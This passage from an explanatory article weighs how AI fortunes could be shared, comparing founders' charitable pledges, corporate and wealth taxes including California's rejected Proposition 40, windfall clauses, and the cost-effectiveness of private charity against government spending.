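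Other industry leaders give less, or give for purposes that have little to do with sharing AI profits. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, fund disease research that uses AI, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, donate computing capacity to scientists and universities, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). These personal gifts don't commit Meta or Nvidia to give away any of their earnings.

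OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has signed the Giving Pledge with his husband, Oliver Mulherin. His fortune comes largely from investments in other start-ups, so if he gave away half of it, he would mostly be sharing gains from outside OpenAI. He has put $14 million into a $60 million study of cash payments, which followed 3,000 lower-income people in Texas and Illinois for three years. About a third received $1,000 a month and the rest $50.

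Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, has gone further than Anthropic's founders. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake in the company into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, their spokesperson told The New York Times. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker they founded, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes such as global health, animal welfare and AI safety.

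### How much could reach charities each year?

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that wealth from leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in "intended" giving. WFTV calls this napkin math based on the companies' valuations. Actual giving would be lower if some donors changed their minds or gave slowly.

The commitments described here could produce that much, but only if the givers spent quickly. Anthropic's three commitments and the OpenAI Foundation's stake total about $378 billion. Spending that evenly over ten years would provide about $38 billion a year, assuming share prices didn't change. Spending 5% a year would provide about $19 billion annually, or about $13 billion without the founders' revocable pledges.

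| Assumption | Giving per year |
|---|---|
| All of the commitments, spent over ten years | $38 billion |
| All of the commitments, at 5% a year | $19 billion |
| Without the founders' pledges, at 5% a year | $13 billion |

Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so Ransohoff's $37 billion would add about 6%. Canelakes calculates that $144 billion of Anthropic's commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, equals nearly a quarter of the same figure. But donors can give that $144 billion only once, while the $617 billion is a single year's giving.

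Charities may also struggle to absorb the money quickly. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to growth. Some recipients have no phone, so the charity has raised money to build a supply chain for handsets that cost about $15. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but he finds that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

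Far less money has a definite purpose so far. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. It has also promised $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027, and it shares a separate $200 million commitment with the Gates Foundation for work on health and farming. These commitments total $600 million, or about 0.24% of the $248 billion in shares.

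Much of even that is still a promise. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money has gone to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and GLIDE, a San Francisco charity. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending rather than charity.

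## How can a government tax wealth that comes from AI?

The US federal government collected $4.485 trillion between October 2025 and July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). That averages about $449 billion a month, which is more than the $378 billion combined value of Anthropic's three commitments and the OpenAI Foundation's stake. But most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's pay, and AI could reduce that revenue just when more people need help.

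### How AI could erode existing taxes

Individual income taxes supplied 53% of those receipts, and social insurance taxes, which workers and employers pay on wages, supplied 34%. Corporate income taxes supplied less than 7%. Not all of the 87% from individual income and social insurance taxes depends on jobs, because part of the income tax falls on investments. The tax that employers and others withhold, mostly from pay, is a better guide to how much revenue depends on jobs. It made up about two-thirds of receipts in the first seven months of the fiscal year, based on figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026).

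The labour share, the part of business output that goes to workers, fell to 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website. The decline started long before today's AI, so it doesn't show that AI is replacing workers. But governments would enter a period of automation with wages already making up a smaller share of the economy.

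Across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, taxes average 34.9% of the cost of employing someone, while the corporate tax rate averages 20.2%, according to the Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year to employ a translator, including $34,900 in tax. If it replaces her with an AI service that costs $10,000, its profit rises by $90,000 and it owes about $18,000 more in corporate tax. The AI provider may owe some tax on its $10,000, and shareholders may owe more when they receive dividends or sell their shares. But if competition forces the company to pass the saving on to customers, there is no extra profit to tax.

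Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out the most that a government could ever raise from taxing labour. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council, but Korinek and Lockwood wrote the paper without the company's input.) If *α* is the share of income that goes to capital and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls, the maximum as a share of output is:

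(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

With *ε* at 0.5 and a third of income going to capital, the ceiling is 50% of output. If capital's share rises to 90%, the ceiling falls to about 9.5%, and reaching it would take a 95% tax on wages. A smaller share of a much larger output might still be plenty of money, but in this example the economy would have to grow to more than five times its original size for the government to raise the same amount.

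Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes wage insurance and retraining grants if unemployment is around 5%, and expanded unemployment insurance at 10%. Beyond that, it says, governments will need new sources of tax revenue. It also says that employers' voluntary efforts to retrain workers are no substitute for a government response that applies to every company.

### Taxing company profits

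Governments that want to replace taxes on wages have several options, and each has a gap.

| Tax | What it takes a share of | When the money arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | Profits after costs | Each profitable year | Companies that run losses, and rises in share prices |
| Excess-profits tax | Profits above a normal return | Years of very high profits | Ordinary profits, and rises in share prices |
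| Capital gains tax | The rise in an asset's value | When the owner sells | Gains the owner never sells |
| Wealth tax | What a person owns | On a set date | Exempt or hidden assets, and people who leave in time |
| Consumption tax | What people spend | At each purchase | Wealth the owner never spends |
| Tax on automated labour | Robots, computing power or AI services | When a business owns or uses them | Anything outside the legal definition |

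The corporate income tax already exists, so a government only has to change the rate. But it brings in little while companies are investing heavily. A company that builds a data centre can deduct the cost as the equipment wears out, along with the interest on its loans. Korinek and Lockwood note that where the law allows faster deductions, the tax can become a subsidy for debt-financed investments. American corporate tax receipts fell by 23% in the first seven months of fiscal 2026 compared with the year before, during the AI boom.

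The Windfall Trust suggests a higher tax rate for the biggest earners. A company with $100 billion in profits might pay 30% or more, while a small business pays 20%. The same company would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause. Companies could try to avoid the higher rate by splitting into smaller ones, and a high national rate also encourages them to book profits abroad.

A large profit isn't necessarily excessive. If investors put $1 trillion into a company that earns $100 billion a year, they get 10%, which may be no more than they needed to take the risk. Economists call that minimum the normal return. If they had put in only $200 billion, most of the same profit would be economic rent, meaning profit above what was needed to make the investment worthwhile. A tax on the normal return can prevent an investment, but in theory a tax on rent can't, because the investment is still worth making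 after the tax.

An excess-profits tax is meant to fall on rent. The neatest version is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but gives no deduction for interest. Suppose the rate is 25% and a company invests $100 million. The deduction is worth $25 million, so the company puts in only $75 million. If the project returns $110 million a year later, the company pays $27.5 million in tax and keeps $82.5 million, a 10% return on its $75 million, which is what it would have earned without the tax. If the project returns $200 million, the company keeps $150 million and doubles its money, again the same return as without the tax. The government in effect becomes a partner that covers a quarter of the cost in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds.

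If a tax on AI profits is not to deter investment, the government has to share losses as well as gains, because many AI projects are expensive and may fail. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion on a new system, nine fail and the tenth brings in $110 billion. The winner's $100 billion profit looks excessive, but investors as a group have earned only 10%. If a government takes half of that profit and gives the losers nothing, the group gets back $60 billion for its $100 billion. Investors who expected this would not have funded any of the ten. To preserve their 10% return, a 50% cash-flow tax would have to refund half of what all ten companies spent, including the nine that failed, and few politicians would want to give money to failed AI companies.

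Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on economic rents to become more valuable as capital's share of income grows. They point to monopoly profits and to income from assets whose supply is fixed, such as land, radio spectrum and certain unique datasets. They warn that some assets are scarce only temporarily, and that taxing those heavily would discourage companies from producing more.

### Taxing the owners of AI companies

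A tax on a company's profits affects the value of its owners' shares only indirectly. A capital gains tax applies to the shares directly, but a founder whose stake rises from almost nothing to $20 billion owes nothing on the gain until she sells, and she can borrow against the shares to fund her spending. When she dies, American law generally resets the shares' starting value to their price at that time, so her heirs never owe income tax on the rise during her lifetime. An estate tax may apply, but estate and gift taxes together make up less than 1% of federal receipts.

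In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimated how much wealth escapes tax in this way. California's billionaires had more than $2 trillion by the end of 2025, up 144% in three years, largely because of the AI boom. They paid about 0.2% of their wealth a year in state income tax. The four richest paid 0.04%, or $40 million on every $100 billion.

A government could tax gains every year, whether or not the owner sells. It would then have to decide what to do when prices fall. A founder's tax bill could depend heavily on the date used to value the shares if their price swung as much as Anthropic's did in its first days of trading.

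A wealth tax has a similar problem with dates, though it doesn't matter when the owner made the gain. The harder problem is valuation. In *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), a seminar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the tax economist William Gale warned that if a government taxes only some assets, people will move their money into others, such as gold, art and yachts. Taxing everything would require the government to value assets that nobody is selling. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that a wealth tax on people would be too hard to run. He preferred to tax companies on their market value, since listed companies have public share prices.

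The concern about valuing assets is weaker for AI fortunes than for most others, at least once the companies are listed. A tax authority can now value a founder's stake in Anthropic without an appraiser. This would have been much harder a year ago, when the only guide was the price private investors had last paid.

### California's billionaire tax

Californians voted in November 2026 on a wealth tax that would have reached many of these fortunes. Proposition 40 would have charged billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth, as valued at the end of that year. It would have covered the whole fortune except directly held real estate and most pensions, with a lower rate for fortunes between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. Billionaires could have paid in 2027 or, for an extra charge, over five years. According to the California Secretary of State's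 *Proposition 40 Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, 90% of the money would have gone to health care, and the rest mostly to education and food assistance.

If all seven of Anthropic's founders lived in California on the relevant date, the tax on their shares at the listing price would have been about $7 billion, a sixteenth of what they have pledged to give away. But unlike the pledges, the tax would have had a fixed due date and penalties for understating wealth.

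Supporters expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. In *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax*, Galle, Gamage and colleagues took 5% of the $2.18 trillion that Forbes attributed to 213 Californian billionaires, then subtracted a tenth for avoidance. They expected little avoidance because 72% of the wealth was in publicly traded shares and the state could audit each of the roughly 200 people. Boll and colleagues also arrived at about $100 billion, but the two estimates aren't independent because Emmanuel Saez worked on both. Some of the researchers behind the expert report had helped draft the measure.

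*Prop 40*, from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, estimated that the tax would raise at most $40 billion. At least six billionaires, including Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, announced that they had left California before the January deadline. Hoover calculated that they took $536 billion of taxable wealth with them. Galle and colleagues replied that people can't usually change their legal residence in a few weeks, because California looks at where they actually live and work. A 5% tax on those six people would have raised about $27 billion. That explains only part of the difference between the estimates, since the same rate on everyone else would still have raised about $82 billion. Hoover also expected exempt assets and disputes over the value of private businesses to reduce the state's revenue.

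The two sides disagreed even more about what would happen afterwards. Hoover argued that departing billionaires would stop paying California income tax for good, leaving the state at least $25 billion worse off. That would require the lost income tax to be worth at least $65 billion today. The state's Legislative Analyst expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year. If future losses count for 5% less with each year of delay, losing $1 billion a year forever is worth $20 billion today, or $50 billion if the loss also grows by 3% a year. Hoover's conclusion therefore requires a larger annual loss than the analyst expected, or one that grows very fast. In a simpler comparison, Fortune (2026) found that even if every billionaire left overnight, the lost income tax would take about 25 years to add up to $100 billion.

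A one-time tax also works only if people believe it won't happen again. David Gamage, one of the drafters, accused Hoover of assuming that billionaires would keep leaving because of a tax they could owe only once. Hoover's Benjamin Jaros replied that it depends on whether billionaires expect another one, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off?* Jaros has a point, since the measure let the legislature amend it by a two-thirds vote, and some supporters already want to try again in 2028.

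California voters rejected the billionaire tax, with 52% against, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bars the state from creating new taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. Only another popular vote can undo it. For now, the result rules out a wealth tax in the state where much of the AI industry's wealth is, but it doesn't bind the federal government or other states.

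Opponents outspent supporters by ten to one, and one committee against the tax raised more than $333 million from donors including Brin. The campaign over Proposition 40 and two measures designed to cancel it accounted for more than half of the record $1 billion in ballot measure spending reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026). This was cheap for the people who would have owed the tax, since Brin alone could have owed $6 billion on shares in Google's parent company that Galle and colleagues estimated were worth about $120 billion.

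Money was one reason the measure failed. Another was opposition from the state's main teachers' union and Governor Gavin Newsom, who turned down an offer to cut the rate to 2%. Voters did support taxes on high incomes. Washington kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado adopted higher rates for top earners, and California extended an existing tax on high incomes. These taxes are easier to pass and collect, but they don't cover the unsold shares that make up most of a founder's fortune.

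### Taxing machines and spending

One option is to tax the machines that replace workers. Bill Gates has suggested a robot tax, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed taxes on automated labour and on returns from AI, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. Supporters can argue that the tax system already favours machines, since employers owe payroll taxes on workers but get deductions for equipment. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two questions behind research on robot taxes: whether the tax system favours machines over workers, and how to replace the revenue from lost jobs.

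The first problem with taxing robots is defining them. Gale told GovAI's seminar that he didn't understand what a robot was, because a washing machine and Microsoft Windows also save labour. A levy on AI use may be easier to define, but a business could avoid the levy by switching to a foreign provider. The defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey makes this objection in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), and it also applies to proposals to charge for each token, the small unit of text that AI models process.

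Korinek and Lockwood would avoid taxing robots and computing power that businesses use, as long as people still own most of the wealth and spend it. Such taxes make it more expensive to produce things, so there is less to share. An exception is a modest tax on technology that replaces workers, which could encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead. This tax would achieve little once human labour had lost most of its value.

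They mainly recommend a broad tax on consumption, such as a value-added tax. People pay it when they spend, whether the money came from wages, dividends or selling shares. They calculate that the rate would have to be about 37.5% if this tax replaced all others in the United States. They would send everyone the same payment, so that people who spend little would receive more than they pay in the tax.

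A consumption tax collects little from people who spend only a tiny part of their wealth. If the founder with $20 billion spends $20 million a year, a 37.5% consumption tax brings in $7.5 million, while the 5% wealth tax would have raised $1 billion. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge this problem in the extreme case where AI systems or a few very rich owners reinvest nearly everything. Governments would then have to tax capital directly. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best rate is about 4% a year, which matches how much more people value having something now than a year later.

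### Does taxing capital make everyone poorer?

The economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd argued in the 1980s that governments should eventually stop taxing the return on capital, mainly because such a tax compounds. If savings earn 5% a year and the government takes 30% of the return, the saver earns 3.5% after tax. She has 1.4% less after one year than she would have had without the tax, and 51% less after 50 years. A consumption tax with a constant rate takes the same share whenever she spends, so it gives her no reason to spend early.

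Less saving also means less investment. Workers then have fewer machines and buildings to work with, so they produce less and their wages fall. Judd concluded that in the long run even a government that cared only about workers would choose not to tax capital. Korinek and Lockwood reach a similar result. In their model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax, adjust the tax on wages to match, and raise the same money without leaving anybody worse off.

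This is a strong argument for letting people keep the normal return on new investment, but it has important limits for AI. It doesn't apply to rent, which may make up much of an AI fortune. It also assumes that a consumption tax can rise as far as necessary. Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital is worthwhile if evasion or politics limits the consumption tax. The benefit to workers also depends on machines making them more productive. If AI does the work instead of them, more investment may do nothing for their wages.

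In 2020, Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning re-examined the original models and found that the best long-run tax rate on capital falls to zero in Judd's model only if savers are fairly willing to shift their spending from one year to another. If they are less willing, they respond to higher future taxes by saving more now to protect their later income. The government can then keep taxing capital indefinitely, and the best rate never falls to zero. Even when the best rate does fall to zero, it can take centuries to get there. Elsewhere in their analysis, Korinek and Lockwood describe the less willing savers as the more realistic case.

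The theory therefore gives a government good reason to be careful about taxing new investment, but it is not a good reason to leave AI wealth untaxed. A founder's gains on shares she received when the company was worth almost nothing are very different from the steady 5% return in the example.

### A binding clause can discourage investment too

A windfall clause can reduce the value of a company's shares as much as a tax does, although companies might prefer the clause because it seems kinder to investors. The effect on shareholders depends on how much money leaves the company, not who receives it. Suppose a company earns $10 a share every year and investors want a 10% return, so each share is worth $100. If a government takes a tenth of future profits, the shareholder's part falls to $9 and the share's value to $90. The value also falls to $90 if the company signs an enforceable contract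 to give a tenth of its profits to charity. The amounts may differ slightly because a company can often deduct a donation and may gain some goodwill from it.

A windfall commitment and a surtax have similar effects on new investment. Say a company is considering a $100 billion data centre that would earn $20 billion a year, or $15.8 billion after the 21% corporate tax. Under the Windfall Clause's 20% rate, it would keep $11.8 billion, still enough for investors who want a 10% annual return. Under the 50% rate, it would keep only $5.8 billion, or $7.9 billion if it could deduct the donation, so it wouldn't build. A 50% surtax would also stop the project.

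The clause caps the rate at 50%, partly to leave companies a reason to keep investing. The cap may be enough in practice, because much of a profit large enough to reach that rate would probably be rent. But the clause bases payments on the size of profits rather than the return on investment, so it can take part of the normal return, as an ordinary profits tax does. Lowering the thresholds to raise money sooner would also affect investment sooner.

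Korinek and Lockwood are more optimistic, and group windfall clauses with public wealth funds as ways to share AI's gains without the distortions of taxing the normal return. They are right about shares that a fund or charity already owns. If the company sells new shares at a fair price to pay for a data centre, the new investors get the full return on their money, and the fund or charity's percentage stake shrinks. A clause based on profits differs because the distributor takes 20% of what the data centre earns without having helped pay for it.

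Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has features of both. The 5% it already holds shouldn't discourage anyone from investing. The possible additions are more like a tax on growth. If the company's value rose from $1.5 trillion to $2.25 trillion and the board added 2% of its shares, the fund would receive $45 billion, or 6% of the increase. That is a low rate, and investors may expect to lose even less because the board can choose not to add the shares.

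The founders' pledges cost other shareholders nothing, because the founders would be giving away their own shares. California's tax would also have cost other shareholders nothing, because it would have fallen on billionaires and not on their companies. Galle and colleagues give the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have paid the tax by selling a twentieth of his shares and still owned about 13% of Meta. Taxes and pledges on existing fortunes are less likely to slow investment than those on a company's future profits, as long as future founders don't expect to face them too.

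## Do private givers spend the money better than governments?

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe and colleagues give three reasons for private spending: the best charities can often do more good per dollar than national governments, governments favour their own citizens, and the distributor could pass the money to a government if that government proved the better spender. But they thought it unclear whether the clause would do better than a tax in effectiveness, equality or legitimacy.

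### The price of saving a life

GiveWell, a nonprofit that searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimates that its top four save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, vitamin A supplements are the cheapest of the four per life saved, and mosquito nets are the most expensive. A net costs about $6, but most children who sleep under one would have survived without it, so saving one life takes roughly 900 nets.

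Rich governments will pay far more to save a life at home than GiveWell expects to spend saving one with malaria nets. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million when it weighs a project's costs and benefits, about 2,600 times GiveWell's figure. The British government will typically spend up to about $1 million, according to Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life*. That is about 180 times GiveWell's figure.

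These figures exaggerate the gap, because the government ones are upper limits and the charity ones are averages. For example, a crash barrier that saves a life for $200,000 easily passes the American test. It is fairer to compare the most each funder will pay. Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker, wants its health programmes to gain a year of healthy life for $100 or less, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). NICE, which decides which medicines the National Health Service in England should offer, uses a limit of £25,000 to £35,000 for a similar measure. Even the lower figure is more than 250 times Coefficient's limit.

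NICE can go as high as £300,000 for an ultra-rare disease, because companies find it hard to develop and test a drug for so few patients. A funder that only wanted the most health for its money wouldn't do this. The British government has decided that people with rare diseases should get treatment too, so it isn't really pursuing the same goal as GiveWell.

Most of the gap comes from where the patients live, not from who pays. Nearly every child in a rich country already gets the cheapest life-saving treatments, so saving another life there costs much more. A philanthropist who buys a scanner for a San Francisco hospital therefore pays a lot for each life saved, while a government that hands out mosquito nets in Burkina Faso saves lives as cheaply as a charity would. Governments in poorer countries can run good programmes too. In *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, researchers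 at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, recommend small payments to families who complete a child's vaccinations, which one of them had evaluated in a government programme in Pakistan.

The first premise therefore depends heavily on the second. Charities beat governments on this measure mainly because they are free to spend abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise attribute part of the charities' advantage to inequality between countries and the strength of domestic interests.

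### What governments get for their money at home

Economists can compare public programmes using the marginal value of public funds (MVPF). This is the amount recipients would be willing to pay for a programme's benefits, divided by the programme's net cost to the government, which includes its effects on future budgets. Suppose a government spends $1,000 on health care for a child whose family values it at $1,500. If she grows up healthier, earns more and pays an extra $700 in tax, the net cost is $300 and the MVPF is 5.

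A cash payment that doesn't change anyone's behaviour has an MVPF of 1. If a $1,000 payment leads the recipient to work less and pay $250 less in tax, the MVPF falls to 0.8. When a programme benefits its recipients and brings the government more money than it costs, economists call its MVPF infinite.

In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020) calculated the marginal value of public funds (MVPF) for 133 US policy changes over half a century. Spending on the health and education of low-income children had a far higher MVPF than most spending on adults.

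| Policy | MVPF |
|---|---|
| Health and education of low-income children | Above 5 on average |
| Perry Preschool (early education) | About 44 |
| Abecedarian (early education) | 12 |
| Health insurance for adults | 0.40 to 1.63 |
| Housing vouchers and food stamps | 0.65 to 1.04 |
| Tax credits and cash welfare for low-income households | Below 0 to 1.20 |
| Cuts in top income tax rates | 1.16 to infinity |

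Four large expansions of children's health insurance returned an average of $1.78 to the government for every dollar it first spent, and three of the four fully paid for themselves. If a foundation had paid for the same insurance, the children would still have grown up to pay more tax, but the Treasury would have collected it, and the foundation would have had to find new money for the next group of children.

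The last row of the table concerns how governments raise the money. If cutting top tax rates has an MVPF of 1.16, then raising a dollar from top earners costs them $1.16. A government that spends that dollar on poor children can give them more than $5 of benefit, which most people would consider a good trade. But if the true value is infinite, raising the rate brings in no extra money. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out either case. For the 1981 cut in the top rate from 70% to 50%, the range includes both 1 and infinity.

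Some spending on young people had lower returns, including job training and college subsidies that didn't lead students to complete more education. The job training results weaken the case for retraining as a solution to unemployment caused by AI. A programme with a low MVPF can still be worth funding, since a voter may prefer giving 80 cents of benefit to a disabled person over giving a dollar to someone richer.

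The MVPF also can't be compared directly with GiveWell's estimates, because it counts a dollar of benefit equally whoever gets it. Coefficient gives more weight to poor people. On its scale, a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year scores 1, and its current minimum for global health grants is about 1,000. If a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, an American programme with an MVPF of 5 for families on $25,000 would score about 10. So the best global health charities would still score far higher than a very good domestic programme. Programmes that pay for themselves are the exception, because they eventually cost the government nothing and leave it with as much to spend on anything else.

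### The best charity and the average gift

O'Keefe and colleagues compare governments with the best charities, but most donations go elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that $152 billion of the $617.2 billion Americans gave in 2025 went to congregations and other religious institutions, by far the largest category. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in roughly the same period (*Metrics Report 2025*), about 7 cents for every $100 of American giving. It expects the programmes it funded to save about 86,000 lives.

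However, the average gift isn't a very good guide to what AI donors will do. Individuals gave $394 billion of the 2025 total and foundations gave $117 billion, according to Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *The Giving USA 2026 Report Deserves a Closer Look*, so it mostly reflects the habits of individual donors. But Spear's reports that, despite the ties between Anthropic's staff and effective altruism, only a little over 60 current and former employees, equal to about 1% of the company's present workforce, have signed a well-known pledge to give away 10%.

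Very large donors fund different kinds of things. The computer entrepreneur Michael Dell committed $6 billion to investment accounts for children, about 14 times what GiveWell directed in 2025. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, spent tens of millions of dollars paying off medical debts. The first great American philanthropists, such as Carnegie and Rockefeller, built libraries and universities. These examples come from Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 conversation between Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, and Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive.

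Berger expects well under half of the new AI money to follow the advice of organisations like his own, Coefficient. About half of the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions, and many individual donors won't follow the advice either. Coefficient spends about a tenth as much as the Gates Foundation. Besides measurable health programmes, Coefficient itself also funds scientific research, farm-animal welfare and campaigns to build more housing in the United States, of which it has historically been the largest funder.

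If only a third of $38 billion a year went to the most effective charities, that would still be nearly $13 billion, about 30 times GiveWell's 2025 total. Nobody knows whether the other two-thirds would do more or less good than public spending, because most of it would go to causes without anything like an MVPF estimate.

### How quickly donors spend

Money does no good while it sits in an investment account, however well its owner eventually spends it. Ransohoff's estimate assumed that donors would give away about 10% of the money each year. Reich doubts this, because wealthy Americans in earlier waves of philanthropy gave closer to 1% or 1.5%. At 1.5%, the $378 billion in Anthropic's commitments and the OpenAI Foundation would provide less than $6 billion in giving a year, instead of about $38 billion.

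Reich and Berger disagreed about donor-advised funds, which held roughly $326 billion in the United States as of 2024. Reich called them a scandal because donors get the full tax benefit at once, and the organisation that holds the account earns fees for as long as the money stays in it. Berger replied that the funds pay out about 20% a year on average, far more than the 5% typical of foundations.

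Both could be right, because the average doesn't show how much payouts vary between accounts. If half of all accounts paid out 40% a year and the other half paid nothing, the average would be 20%. Sponsors of these funds don't publish figures for each account. According to Spear's, Ransohoff thinks Anthropic's employees could put up to $60 billion into these funds. That would pay out $12 billion a year at Berger's 20% but only $900 million at Reich's 1.5%.

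AI donors may still move faster than earlier ones. Reich pointed out that many of them believe AI will make the world much richer within 10 or 20 years, so their money would do more good now than later. Governments rarely delay spending. The US government, for example, spends all its tax revenue each year and borrows more.

### How much can charities absorb?

The sums involved are small next to public spending, though they may at first look too large for charities to handle. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* quotes Berger comparing $40 billion a year to four or five Gates Foundations, but India alone spends about $210 billion a year on social protection, such as pensions and support for poor families.

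When givers fund the best programmes first, later dollars do less good. GiveWell compares programmes with a benchmark based on giving cash to very poor people. In 2025 it generally considered only programmes that it expected to do at least 8 times as much good as the benchmark, and it estimates that its grants that year averaged 16 times. It has since lowered the minimum to 6 times, which it expects to allow about $90 million in grants this year that it might not otherwise have made, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). A dollar spent at the new minimum does about three-eighths as much good as the average dollar did in 2025.

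Coefficient has halved its own minimum from about 2,000 to about 1,000, which it says is roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. Most of the AI money that prompted this hasn't arrived yet, but Coefficient is spending more now because it expects the cheapest opportunities to disappear once other donors start giving to the same programmes.

The decline has a limit, though, because people in extreme poverty can always use more cash. GiveWell now estimates that GiveDirectly's cash programme does three to four times as much good as its original benchmark. On Coefficient's rough conversion, that is worth about 700 to 900 times as much as giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000. CGD's researchers estimate that providing cash continuously to everyone in extreme poverty would cost about $500 billion a year, so donors would run out of money long before they had reached everyone.

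The harder problem is building organisations that can spend the money. GiveDirectly spent about $100 million on international programmes in 2024 and says it could reach $1.4 billion within a few years. GiveWell has expanded its research team from 38 people to 79 in two years and expects to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026. CGD's researchers cite an estimate that the advisers AI donors trust would have to grow five- or tenfold. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) also raises the concern that there may be too few solid plans and people able to carry them out. Coefficient Giving is now offering $10 million to $50 million or more to new funds that could each eventually absorb at least $100 million.

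Some donors make the problem worse by insisting on a small staff. Reich finds that Silicon Valley's rich want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring many people. He finds that they can usually manage only two of the three. The Gates Foundation meant to keep its staff small but now employs between one and two thousand people.

CGD's researchers are more optimistic, because they would send much of the money through organisations that are already large. The charities BRAC and the International Rescue Committee (IRC) each spend $1 billion or more a year. The World Bank's trust funds, which carry out projects with donors' money, disbursed $26.6 billion in 2025, 42% more than the year before. (The researchers say they have worked closely with some of the organisations they recommend, so they may be biased.)

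Their costings show how much of this demand is temporary:

| Programme | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Livestock, cash and coaching for 52 million very poor people in 18 countries | $13 billion, once |
| Malaria vaccination | $4 billion to $5 billion by 2030 |
| Catch-up teaching for children who can't read | $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, then $600 million a year |
| Treatment for 10 million severely malnourished children | $450 million a year |
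| Small payments to families for completing vaccinations | Up to $600 million a year |

Together these come to about $23 billion at most, and most of that is a one-time cost. Spending $50 billion every year would therefore mean relying heavily on cash or extending the first programme to many more countries. Reaching all 847 million people in extreme poverty with that programme would cost about $212 billion, or more than five years of giving at $40 billion a year.

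*The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismisses the worry that charities can't absorb the money, since American giving grew by $30 billion last year without any trouble. That growth is good evidence that donors can give the money away, but not that they can do so at anything like GiveWell's standard, because churches, universities and hospitals can accept a large donation far more easily than a new health charity can.

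### Did private money replace foreign aid in 2025?

In 2025 the United States cut its foreign aid, which gave private donors a chance to step in. CGD reports that disbursements fell to about $50 billion, from an average of about $75 billion in the previous three years, while Berger puts the cuts at roughly $40 billion a year. Much of the money had paid for the kind of health programmes that effective altruists favour.

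GiveWell responded with 25 grants worth $53 million that directly addressed urgent needs, two-thirds of it to prevent and treat malaria. It has made around $50 million in similar grants so far in 2026. The 2025 grants were useful and fast, but they equalled only about 0.2% of the $25 billion fall in disbursements.

Total American giving rose by 5.7% in 2025, or about $33 billion, according to Giving USA's *U.S. charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*. That increase was larger than the fall in aid, but donors gave to the causes they already cared about, and few had any reason to track which clinics had lost their American funding. eJewishPhilanthropy reports that many nonprofits are still struggling to make up for federal cuts. The IRC estimates that at least 20 million children suffer from severe malnutrition each year in the countries where it treats the condition, and says that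 aid cuts have left it able to treat only 600,000.

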